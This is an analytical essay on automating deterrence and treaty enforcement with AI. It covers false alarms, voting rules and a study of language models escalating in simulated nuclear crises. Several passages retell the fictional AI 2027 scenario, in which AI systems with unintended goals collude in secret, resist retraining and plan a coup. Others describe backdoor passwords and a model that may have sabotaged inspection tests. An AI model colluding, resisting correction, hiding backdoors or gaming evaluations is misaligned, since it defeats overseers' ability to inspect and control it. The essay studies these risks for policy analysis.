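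The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 and offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of victims, and putting things right has cost several billion euros. Paying compensation has taken years, partly because officials have to reconstruct old decisions family by family.

### What would carry over to a national budget

Automation can repeat a familiar mistake on a large scale. Agrawal and Fox (2026), in *The Smarter State?*, argue that AI loosens long-standing limits on information and administration in tax enforcement and budgeting. Those limits also restrict how many errors a government can make. If one review in ten is wrong, going from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 a week raises the number of errors from 2,000 to 104,000 a year. The courts and complaints offices that have to correct these errors do not grow at the same rate.

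A budget system that froze a ministry's funds or rejected a supplier could also reverse the burden of proof, so that the people affected might have to show it was wrong, perhaps without knowing what data it had used. Ministries and large companies have lawyers and accountants, so they could contest a decision more effectively than an unemployed person with missing payslips, but a small supplier might not be able to.

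The suppressed warnings are probably the most important precedent. In both countries, lawyers inside the administration identified the problem years before the government accepted it. Nothing in the software prevented ministers from ending its use, but the ministers had promised savings or a crackdown on fraud, and admitting the error would have been expensive. The UAE's plan creates a similar pressure because the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI, which gives them less reason to report that an agent is making bad payments.

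The Australian and Dutch cases weaken the assumption that governments can easily correct financial mistakes. Australia took about three years to concede that the Robodebt calculation was unlawful, and the Dutch took longer, even though both governments were free to change course at any time. A spending rule meant to deter an attack would be designed to make changing course harder. If a false trigger called up reservists, officials might recover the money within months, but a foreign rival could respond to the mobilisation within days.

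Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The Australian and Dutch governments expected to collect money from the people they wrongly accused, whereas a false military trigger would cost the treasury money, so finance officials would have more reason to notice it and object. The Dutch scandal also shows that limiting software to giving advice is not enough protection when the officials acting on that advice apply an unjust rule.

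Neither case provides an error rate for today's AI agents. An agent might avoid Robodebt's mistake by detecting that someone had changed jobs and requesting payslips. But its own errors might be harder to find. Anyone who understood income averaging could show on one page why it was wrong, and lawyers did so before the scheme began. An agent that bases its decisions on thousands of invoices, forecasts and intelligence reports may have no single faulty rule for a lawyer to find. Its errors might also differ from case to case, making it harder for the people affected to recognise that they had the same complaint.

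## Could rival states hand enforcement of a peace to a shared AI system?

A shared AI enforcer would use its own weapons or money to punish whichever of two rival states broke a settlement. It would bind both states, unlike an automatic threat or spending rule, which binds one. This could help when both would rather settle than fight, but one expects the other to break the settlement later.

### Why a settlement can fail when power shifts

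In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein takes the bargaining model of war from a 1995 article by James Fearon and applies it to conflict between people and AI systems. War destroys resources, so some division of whatever is in dispute should leave both sides better off than fighting. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

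Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war. An even split would give them 50 each, so both should prefer it.

Now suppose one state is rearming, and its chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. It will then expect 80 from war, and its rival will expect 0. The rising state could therefore demand between 80 and 100 of the territory's value, leaving its rival with at most 20. The rival does better by attacking now, which gives it an expected 40. The rising state would be willing to promise to keep the even split, because that is better for it than an immediate war, but next year it would gain by breaking the promise.

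An enforcer could make the promise believable. The rising state could gain up to 50 by breaking the even split, if its rival gave up everything without a fight. A penalty of 100 would therefore deter it as long as it thought punishment more than 50% likely. The rival could then expect the split to last and would have no reason to attack first.

The enforcer would not help if the two states disagreed about who would win a war. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 gives both 60, so they would not sign the treaty that the system is supposed to enforce.

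### Where the enforcer would get its power

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that countries with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between their interests, and then give those systems the military power to enforce it. They call the idea speculative, but think it could solve commitment problems. The paper is more broadly about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would let institutions pursue fixed goals for millions of years.

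A shared AI institution would enforce its rules with a military commanded by AI systems. These systems would also watch anyone who might threaten the institution, which would stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution of similar strength. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, but they do not claim that it is likely. The plan also depends on solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. An institution this powerful could hold any rising state to a treaty, but the governments that created it might never be able to take its power back.

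In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, the United States and China enforce a treaty by jointly designing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that will always obey it. Both then gradually replace their existing AI systems with it. If one state backs out when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that now obeys the treaty as well as all of its adversary's. If each side started with 100 units of infrastructure, the defector would have 70 against 130.

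A stronger state would have less to fear. If it started with 200 units and its adversary with 100, it would still have 160 against 140 after replacing a fifth of its systems. It would be outnumbered only after replacing more than a quarter. The weaker state would therefore have little protection at the start. In the story, the two countries reduce this danger by upgrading at the same pace, and they can replace their most important chips first. The calculation also assumes that all military power runs on the replaced systems, but a nuclear submarine's crew could still obey its old government.

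*AI 2027* has two endings, and the treaty system, Consensus-1, betrays people in both. In one, the American and Chinese AI systems have both developed goals their makers did not intend. They design Consensus-1 to serve those goals, and it eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, which the document version tells in full, only the Chinese system has such goals. It secretly offers the American system a deal, and the mechanism that enforces the public treaty also enforces this one. China's government later falls in a coup that the AI systems had planned for years.

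These events are invented, so they are not evidence that a treaty system would fail, and the scenario's writers do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. But the story does illustrate a practical difficulty, because governments that need a superintelligence to design their enforcer must already be able to trust that superintelligence.

### How many members should have to agree?

More than two parties might need to join. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project's follow-up to the scenario, three leading American companies are within a month of one another, instead of one company being dominant. A group of states could also keep the final decision on whether to retaliate and make it by vote.

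*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition that jointly owns its weapons. No such coalition exists. NATO's members share in nuclear deterrence, but NATO owns no nuclear weapons and has no joint launch authority. The voters in the model are states facing an outside attacker, though the same choice would arise with several AI judges inside one enforcer.

In one of Aambø's invented cases, four members vote independently on whether to retaliate. Each has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless incident for an attack, and a 75% chance of voting to retaliate after a real one. If any single member can trigger retaliation, the chance of false retaliation is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Requiring all four to agree cuts that to 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, but it also cuts the chance of retaliating after a real attack to 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

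The last column of the table applies the earlier deterrence threshold, which Aambø also derives, to an attacker that would lose 10 if the coalition retaliated.

| Votes needed | False retaliation after a harmless incident | Real attacks answered | Real attacks missed | Largest gain that would not tempt the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 34.4% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 2,550 |
| 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 94.9% | 5.1% | 187 |
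| 3 of 4 | 0.4% | 73.8% | 26.2% | 28 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.01% | 31.6% | 68.4% | 4.6 |

Aambø chooses a rule by subtracting the rate of false retaliation from the rate of true retaliation. This is the same gap between *q* and *e* that mattered in the Estonia experiments. The gap is widest, at about 90 percentage points, when the rule requires two of four votes. Aambø calls this the majority rule, although two is only half of four, and finds that it is usually best in his other cases too.

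That method treats a false retaliation as no worse than a missed one and doesn't account for how often harmless incidents happen. Over 50 such incidents, the coalition should expect two or three false retaliations if it requires two votes to retaliate, but only about 0.2 if it requires three. The two-vote rule might therefore be tolerable if retaliation means sanctions, but not if it means nuclear strikes.

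The severity of the punishment should therefore influence the voting rule. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attacker that would gain 10 and lose 1,000. A unanimous vote has about a 32% chance of occurring, so a coalition that threatens nuclear retaliation could require unanimity and still deter that attacker. A coalition that threatens only modest sanctions needs a looser rule, which leads to more mistaken punishments, but these do less harm.

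Shared errors would weaken this safeguard, as they would with Lowther and McGiffin's algorithms, and Aambø accepts that real allies would share intelligence and influence one another. In the extreme case, if all four members accepted the same AI system's reading of an incident, they would retaliate falsely 10% of the time and answer 75% of real attacks under every rule in the table. The voting rule would make a difference only if members had their own sensors and analysts.

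Voting is much less useful between two rivals. If both must agree to punish a violation, the state that committed it can refuse. If either can order punishment alone, it can have the other punished for an invented violation. Aambø avoids this problem by assuming that members vote honestly. Two rivals would have to add neutral members or let the AI system judge violations itself.

If a single AI system were the judge, nobody could outvote it when it was wrong. Across Aambø's cases, equal voting averaged 0.93 on an accuracy score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, while letting one member decide alone averaged 0.72. An AI system might, however, be more accurate than any of his imaginary states.

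### Inspection and hidden access

Neither state should accept a shared AI enforcer that it cannot inspect. In the scenario *AI 2027*, American diplomats tell China that its AI system is probably pursuing its own goals, and offer to prove it if they can examine the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse, but agree to run tests designed by the American AI system on their own computers. The Chinese system passes, and the Americans reply that it may have sabotaged the tests.

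A jointly built system would avoid part of this dispute, since both states would have the weights from the start. They would still need tools to interpret the weights, and might not trust tools that the other side had made. Each would also have to confirm that the system it had inspected was the one controlling the weapons.

Even full access might not reveal a backdoor. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a system could behave well in every test but badly when it received an input that testers could not produce, such as the two prime factors of a very large number. The system can check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody can work them out in a reasonable time. A programmer who had kept the factors could use them as a secret password.

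Studying the system's internal workings might expose such a password. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI whose workings are very easy to study. They are less sure about cybersecurity, because concentrating power in one institution might let a single hack do worldwide damage.

Suspicion alone could prevent an agreement. Suppose the rival in the earlier example must give up its weapons to join, and would be left with nothing if the rising state had a hidden way into the AI system. If the rival thinks the chance of this is *h*, it values the treaty at 50 × (1 − *h*). That is more than the 40 it expects from attacking now only if *h* is below 20%. The rival might therefore attack an honest rising state that could not prove it had no hidden access.

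### What counts as a violation?

The treaty has to specify what the system should punish. A limit on troops near a border is easy to state, and satellites can help check it. A ban on preparing an attack is much harder to state and check, because the same trucks can carry troops to an invasion or to an exercise. But if the treaty listed only things a sensor can count, states could sidestep it as easily as any other published rule.

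Computers can store a treaty's wording almost perfectly for a very long time, but this does not ensure that a system will apply it sensibly to a weapon nobody had imagined when the states signed. Finnveden and colleagues propose also storing AI judges that understand the purpose of the rules. In a difficult case, the institution would start several fresh copies of a judge, give them the evidence in different orders and let them compare conclusions. If the copies disagreed, the institution would know that the order of the evidence had influenced them. Agreement would not prove them right, because they would all share any mistaken assumption they started with.

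When the judges could not settle a case, the institution could choose an option that was imperfect but not disastrous. For an armed enforcer, that would usually mean holding fire. A state that knew this could exploit it by keeping its violations ambiguous, for instance by sending soldiers without uniforms across a border.

### Changing the treaty or leaving it

If either state can leave at will, the commitment problem returns. The rising state will leave once it is strong enough to take more, and its rival, expecting this, will want to attack first. But an arrangement with no exit could bind both states permanently to a drafting mistake. In *AI 2027*, the shared AI system, Consensus-1, puts the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain the system, so the two governments could not correct a mistake in the treaty even if they agreed to.

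*AGI and Lock-in* describes a more flexible institution that resists every change except those made through an approved route, such as a vote. The states could also commit for a few decades at first and extend the commitment later. Two rivals could require both signatures for any amendment, which would protect the weaker state but could also block a revision that the rising state had good reason to want.

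A treaty with a fixed term might be enough if the term were long. Suppose the rival values each year's income from the territory 5% less than the previous year's, and expects half the income while the treaty lasts and a tenth afterwards. The treaty would have to last at least 28 years for the rival to prefer it to attacking now. When the treaty expired, the rising state could demand more, but by then the rival would be too weak to gain from a war.

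Rivals unwilling to give an AI system control of weapons could start by giving it control of money. In a hypothetical scheme, each state would deposit assets with a neutral custodian, and the system would transfer a violator's deposit to the other side. If the rising state would gain 50 by breaking the treaty and expected to be caught nine times in ten, its deposit would have to exceed about 56 to deter it, which is more than half the value of the disputed territory. The custodian could delay a transfer for a few weeks so that people could check the system's judgement. But the assets would have to be held in some country's banks, and its government could seize or withhold them, so the two rivals would also have to trust a third state.

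## How could an automated system start the war it was meant to prevent?

An automated deterrent acts on what its sensors and computers report, whether only one state has such a system or both do. During the Cold War, warning systems on both sides reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and people worked out in time that the reports were false. A state that removes people from the decision has to weigh the attacks it might deter against the risk of starting a war over a false alarm.

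### Three attacks that never happened

The United States began operating a missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, at the start of October 1960. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, planners expected the finished network to detect 99% of missile raids and reject false alarms caused by meteors and the atmosphere. On 5 October the radar picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system classed them as a possible attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) puts the system's reported certainty at 99.9%.

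The warning system at Thule had not predicted where any missiles would land, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and missiles, both treated the alarm as false. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* credits an engineer named Holmes, whom colleagues woke at home, with realising that the echoes had taken 2.6 seconds to return and so came from the moon. In a popular story that the Pentagon study does not include, a NORAD officer asked where Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York, which made a Soviet attack unlikely. Budget cuts had left Thule without the tracking radar that was supposed to reduce false alarms, and builders did not finish one until the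 following July.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the software somehow transferred to the live display. Engineers could not reproduce the fault. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion.

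In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an explanation of the false alarm that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the warning satellites showed no matching launches. Officers noticed such discrepancies within a minute, and a conference of commanders dismissed the attack in less than six. By then ten fighters had taken off or were about to, and the president's emergency command aircraft was launched without him. Brown reported that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that tensions with Moscow were low, so people doubted the warning from the start.

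Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes the reports to sunlight reflected off high clouds when the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had learned to expect a massive strike and reasoned that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, but Petrov judged it false in under five minutes.

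It is uncertain whether a different judgement would have led to war. Korobushin, the Soviet missile officer, said his side planned to launch while an attack was under way, but others say it planned to absorb the attack and then retaliate.

A programmer could turn each of these clues into a rule, so that the system ignored the moon, checked the display against the radars and discounted any attack of fewer than 50 missiles. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and nobody had thought of the moon. The rule about small attacks would have helped in 1983 but not in 1979, when the simulated attack was as large as a real one. An enemy who knew that rule would also know how many missiles it could fire without setting off the system.

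### Why a good sensor gives mostly false alarms

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it should detect about one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

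or about 1%. The sensor is accurate, but attacks are so rare that its few mistakes greatly outnumber its successes. The same applies to the 99.9% at Thule, if that figure described only how closely the echoes resembled missiles and took no account of how unlikely an attack was.

For 99% of its alarms to be real, the system could raise a false one only once every 10 million days, or about 27,000 years, and no test could run long enough to confirm a rate that low.

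A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. If the state acts only when two such sensors agree, about 91% of the alarms it acts on are real. But if one false alarm in 100 has a cause that triggers both sensors, that figure drops to about 47%. The satellites and radars were valuable in 1979 because the faulty test software had not affected them.

A government is most likely to switch on an automated system during a crisis, when an attack is also more likely. If the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000, about half of the single sensor's alarms will be real. A president would then have a strong reason to take an alarm seriously, but a machine that launched on every alarm would still be wrong about half the time. Crises may also produce more false alarms, because both sides move forces, jam signals and hold exercises.

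These figures apply to alarms, and a well-designed trigger rule would require more than one. Perimeter, for example, requires both nuclear explosions and a broken link to the leadership. The calculation applies more directly to systems that come closer to firing on warning, as in Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode.

### Attacks deterred against wars started by mistake

Delegation lowers the yearly chance of war only if

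fall in deliberate attacks > rise in false launches.

Suppose a state that leaves launch decisions to humans faces a 0.5% chance each year of being deliberately attacked and a 0.01% chance of launching by mistake. Giving the decision to a machine cuts the chance of attack to 0.2% but raises the chance of a mistaken launch to 0.5%. The state is worse off, even though the machine deters more than half of the attacks, because the risk of a mistaken launch rises by 0.49 percentage points while the risk of attack falls by only 0.3.

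Small yearly risks also accumulate. A 0.5% yearly chance of a false launch adds up to about 14% over 30 years, compared with about 0.3% with humans in charge.

A supporter of automation could reply that the state should switch the system on only in a crisis. The table is based on the assumptions that there are 30 crisis days a year and, generously, that all the deterrent benefit comes from those days.

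| Arrangement | Deliberate attacks a year | False launches a year | Total a year | Chance of war over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.51% | 14% |
| Machine on all year | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.70% | 19% |
| Machine on in crises, with its usual daily risk of error | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 7% |
| Machine on in crises, with ten times that risk | 0.2% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 17% |

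On these figures, using the machine only in crises halves the risk of war if it is no more likely to err in a crisis than at other times. The advantage disappears if errors are more than about seven times as likely on a crisis day as on other days, and nobody knows whether they would be.

The comparison also counts every war as equally bad, but an attack is much more likely to become a two-sided nuclear exchange if a machine controls retaliation. In the earlier example, a human leader retaliated with probability 0.1 and a machine with probability 0.9. With humans deciding, the yearly risk of attack was 0.5%, so the yearly risk of a two-sided exchange was 0.05%. The machine cut the risk of attack to 0.2% but raised the risk of an exchange to 0.18%, even if it never launched by mistake.

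Automatic spending has a better balance of benefit and risk because a mistake does less damage. Suppose a war is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless mobilisation. A rule that cut the yearly chance of war by 0.3 percentage points would then be worth having even if it called up reservists by mistake almost three times a year. But if one false mobilisation in 100 led a frightened neighbour to attack, the state could tolerate only about one false alarm every four years.

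Engineers can measure how often a warning system detects missile launches, and they can count false alarms and failed components. Wainstein and colleagues record that a network of American radio receivers detected 198 of 210 Soviet missile tests in 1966 and 1967, or about 94%. But engineers can't observe how many attacks a rival would have made without the automated system, so they can't measure how many it deterred.

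The historical record is also weak evidence about the risk of a false launch. As far as the public knows, no state has launched nuclear weapons by mistake in the 66 years since the Thule radar opened. That record would be 99% likely if the yearly risk were 0.01%, and still 72% likely if it were 0.5%. People made the launch decisions in the systems behind that record, so it cannot show how often a fully automated system would fail.

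### When two automated systems react to each other

If both sides have automated systems, one system could classify the other's response to a false alarm as an attack. After the American false alarms of 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, starting a chain reaction. The National Security Archive reports that an unnamed official would not rule this out, and hoped that the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's.

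Writers on military AI often compare this danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes how a large sale of stock-index futures set off rapid trading among computer programs, whose responses to falling prices pushed prices down further. Human investors added to the fall by selling too. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 9% at one point, and about $1 trillion in market value disappeared. The article attributes most of the fall to trading algorithms but acknowledges that the definitive cause "remains elusive".

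A simple model shows why both states might fail to see such a spiral coming. Suppose country A's system mobilises 0.9 units for every unit that country B has mobilised, and B's system mobilises 1.3 for every unit of A's. A's rule looks safe, because A always mobilises less than B has. But each full round multiplies A's forces by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. Starting from 10 units, A has about 48 after ten rounds. If B's multiplier were 1.1 instead, the product would be 0.99 and the mobilisation would slowly die down. A can't tell which will happen unless it knows B's rule as well as its own.

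The speed of the responses determines whether anyone can intervene. If each response takes a day, the two governments have almost three weeks to notice the pattern and telephone each other, but if each takes a minute, the ten rounds are over in 20 minutes. Two automatic budget rules that increased ammunition purchases in response to each other could spiral in the same way, but over years, so ministers would have time to stop them.

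Automated retaliation differs from automated trading in several ways. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, and after 2010 regulators added automatic pauses for individual shares, but no authority can halt two armies. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, and falling prices eventually attract buyers, whereas destroying a base gives the state that owned it more reason to fight. Trading programs interact every day, so their designers can learn from small failures, but two retaliation systems might interact for the first time during a major crisis.

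Some retaliation systems would also be less likely to spiral than trading programs. Two systems that each wait for nuclear explosions on their own country's territory will not provoke each other just by going on alert. The danger is greatest for systems that respond to early signs of attack, such as troop movements, jamming or a rival's higher alert level.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes treaties that would make military AI on all sides pause automatically if a measure of escalation, based for instance on the number of combatants and types of weapon, rose too quickly. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) similarly suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. But a pause works only if both sides observe it, and a state that stopped while its rival kept firing could lose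 the war. Each side would need to inspect the other's software, which rivals have good reasons to refuse.

### False data and intruders

Accidental faults happen at random times and usually affect one part of a system, but an intruder can choose the moment and try to deceive several sensors at once. The base-rate calculation therefore gives little guidance about the risk from intruders.

In the 1979 alarm, false data from a simulated attack went automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to Brown's explanation. An intruder who could load the same scenario would also have to falsify the satellite and radar data. That would be harder, but a capable enemy would attempt it.

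The risk also depends on where in the network a launch system gets its data. In June 1980 a faulty component in a small NORAD computer inserted random 2s into messages that should have contained only zeros. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that screens at SAC showed 2 missiles, then 200, and later 2,020. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false attack. A launch system that took its data from the faulty computer would have received reports of thousands of missiles while NORAD saw none. The Pentagon responded by using a separate backup computer and keeping voice lines open between the command centres. The voice lines helped because people at both ends could compare what they saw.

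Designers also have to decide how a system should treat interference. Wainstein and colleagues noted that an enemy could jam, deceive or attack the Thule-type radars, but thought this might warn of an attack. A commander can treat jamming as suspicious and wait for more evidence. If an automated trigger counts jamming as evidence of attack, anyone able to jam it can bring it closer to launching, but if it ignores jamming, an attacker can blind it before striking.

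A third state or a terrorist group that wants two rivals to fight might break into one rival's system and trigger a false launch. Both rivals would lose, but the threat of retaliation would not deter the intruder, because the retaliation would hit someone else.

Hacking could also cause a war without feeding the system any false data. A rival might attack because it wrongly believes its hackers have secretly disabled the system. The system would then retaliate as its owner intended, but it would have failed to deter the attack.

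Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used war games to study such problems. War games can show how players behave when they suspect that someone has broken into their command system, but not how often a real intruder would succeed, which is the figure most needed to judge the balance above.

### Staying just below the trigger

A system that never fires by mistake can still fail if an aggressor gets what it wants without triggering it. Suppose the aggressor wants territory worth 12, and the system retaliates against any seizure worth more than 3. The aggressor can take the territory in four pieces worth 3 each without triggering retaliation. A human government might notice the pattern after the second piece and respond to the whole campaign.

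If the rule instead added up all seizures over a year, the aggressor could take one piece each year. With no time limit, the rule would have to count every old border dispute, and one small incident might push the total over the threshold.

Another approach is to randomize the threshold, which makes the trigger harder to evade. The state could announce that, at each incident, the system will draw a threshold between 0 and 6 and retaliate if the seizure exceeds it. A seizure worth 3 would then have a 50% chance of being punished. If the aggressor would lose 40 when punished, a chance of about 7% would be enough to deter it. But harmless incidents could now trigger retaliation too. If a lost patrol counts as a seizure worth 0.3, it has a 5% chance of setting off retaliation, and 20 such incidents in a year have a 64% chance of doing so at least once.

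An adversary can also evade the sensors. The Thule-type radars covered the northern approaches, so an attacker could avoid them with missiles that flew on low paths or partly orbited the Earth. Wainstein and colleagues note that the Soviet Union began testing orbital weapons in the late 1960s. The United States added other sensors, but these covered only the gaps their designers knew about.

Broadening the rule is also dangerous. Conventional weapons can damage nuclear bases or command posts, so a state might want to include such attacks as a trigger. The Arms Control Association says that India attacked infrastructure linked to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. If so, a Pakistani system with that trigger might have launched nuclear weapons in a war that ended without their use.

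The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law sees the same weakness in its own proposal for automatic pauses, because an aggressor could advance slowly enough to avoid triggering one. It suggests counting subtler kinds of aggression when measuring escalation and letting defenders respond in proportion. Someone would then have to judge what was proportionate, and automatic deterrence was supposed to remove that kind of decision.

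### Could AI make early warning reliable enough?

Much of this objection to automation would disappear if better software could prevent most false alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz report the argument that AI could detect attacks sooner and more accurately, giving leaders more time to think. Some of the history supports this argument. Forden finds that satellites showing no massive attack helped officials dismiss three of the four false alarms he examines. An AI system could compare satellite, radar and display data continuously, and might have caught the contradictions in the 1979 data in a second instead of a minute.

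Fewer false alarms would also help people stay alert. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms could lead officers to ignore a real one. An AI filter that removed nine in ten false alarms would make that less likely, as long as officers did not come to trust it too much.

But even that improvement would leave most alarms false. In the earlier example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the share of real alarms from 1% to about 9%. A hundredfold improvement would raise it to about half. Those are large gains for an adviser to a president, but launching on an alarm alone would still be unsafe.

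Repairs made after one false alarm have also failed to prevent others. After an alarm put bomber crews on alert in June 1980, engineers changed the software to recognise the error if it recurred. It recurred three days later, the new software did not immediately recognise it, and crews started their engines again. Forden points out that these alarms came only seven months after the 1979 alarm, and that officials had already taken steps to prevent a recurrence. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine. The episodes of 1979, 1980 and 1995 each had a different cause, so a repair made after one would not have prevented the next.

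A learned model would especially struggle with new causes of false alarms, because its developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks. The false data in 1979 was itself a simulated attack, so a model that judged only by the pattern on the display might have been more confident than the officers that the attack was real. A model would need data from independent sensors, and training on cases in which those sensors disagreed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that governments may no longer be able to assume they can adequately test the technology in these systems.

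Better warning could still make delegation the safer choice. If AI cut false launches by 90% under both arrangements, the yearly chance of war in the earlier example would be about 0.5% with humans deciding and 0.25% with the machine on all year. But the state would have to run the machine for about 6,000 years without a false launch to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that false launches happen in no more than 0.05% of years. So it would have to rely on simulations, which include only the failures someone has imagined. A state that uses the same AI to advise its officers can benefit from better warning without proving that the system is safe enough to launch by itself.

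## How do AI models behave when they make the decisions in a simulated crisis?

Even with perfect sensors, a state that let a learned model decide how to answer an attack would need to know what the model would choose. Researchers have studied this by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in simulated crises. In the most detailed experiment so far, the models escalated readily, seldom backed down after a nuclear threat and never made a concession. Models escalated less in experiments with other designs, so it is unclear how much of the escalation in the first experiment was due to the models and how much to the game's design.

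### A nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence: Frontier Models Exhibit Sophisticated Reasoning in Simulated Nuclear Crises* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met in six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had the better nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army.

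On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal (a public statement of what it would do) and an action (what it actually did). Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards, so Payne could record every bluff.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that Herman Kahn devised in the 1960s. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 rose from diplomatic protests through conventional war and nuclear threats to a nuclear attack on cities. The models received a description of each option but not its numerical score.

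The seven scenarios were a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, two versions of a rising power challenging a declining one, fear of a nuclear first strike, a plot to overthrow the government, and a military standoff. Four had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited strike on a military target, or an option ranked above it. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) described the same result as threats. Payne gives 95% both for games with nuclear use and for games in which both sides made nuclear signals. But two of the options above a tactical strike are threats to destroy cities, so his count of nuclear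 use may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

Three games ended in a full nuclear attack on cities. Gemini chose the attack in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a random accident built into the rules escalated it to a full attack.

### Threats that did not deter

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, ranging from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to all-out attack. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. The rate was 18% after actions at or above a tactical strike, although an appendix gives 4 of 28 cases, or 14%. With 28 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 31%, even if the cases were independent. Opponents de-escalated only slightly more often after explicit conditional threats, in 77 of 285 cases, or 27%.

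No model chose any of the eight concessions, though a model that was losing might fight less hard. The most accommodating choice the models made was to return forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of their decisions.

Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional attacks, so the 25% can't show whether nuclear threats were less effective than other kinds of pressure. The games also began in the middle of a crisis, so the data can't include cases in which a nuclear arsenal kept an opponent from starting one.

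### A reputation for restraint

When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, despite having the stronger nuclear force. Payne explains that GPT-5.2 signaled restraint, and its opponents treated those signals as reliable and judged that they could safely escalate.

His main evidence is that opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve "highly credible" 51% of the time, more often than any other model's. But that figure includes games with deadlines, and in open-ended games alone it was 43%, slightly below Claude's 46%. Claude also sometimes described GPT-5.2 as a bluffer whose threats it could ignore. Opponents expected GPT-5.2 not to fight, whether because they trusted its restraint or because they disbelieved its threats.

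GPT-5.2 escalated to nuclear use more often when games had deadlines. It reached the tactical nuclear level in all eight games with deadlines, compared with one of six open-ended games, and won six of the eight. In one case it mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose several tactical nuclear strikes just after Gemini had predicted a conventional attack.

An adversary that had seen only the open-ended games might put the chance of a nuclear response at one in six (about 0.17). The attacker in the earlier example would go ahead, because that is below its threshold of 0.2. If a deadline then approached, the chance of a nuclear response might be close to 1. There were too few games to estimate real probabilities of retaliation, but they show how a model could fail to deter an attack and still be extremely dangerous.

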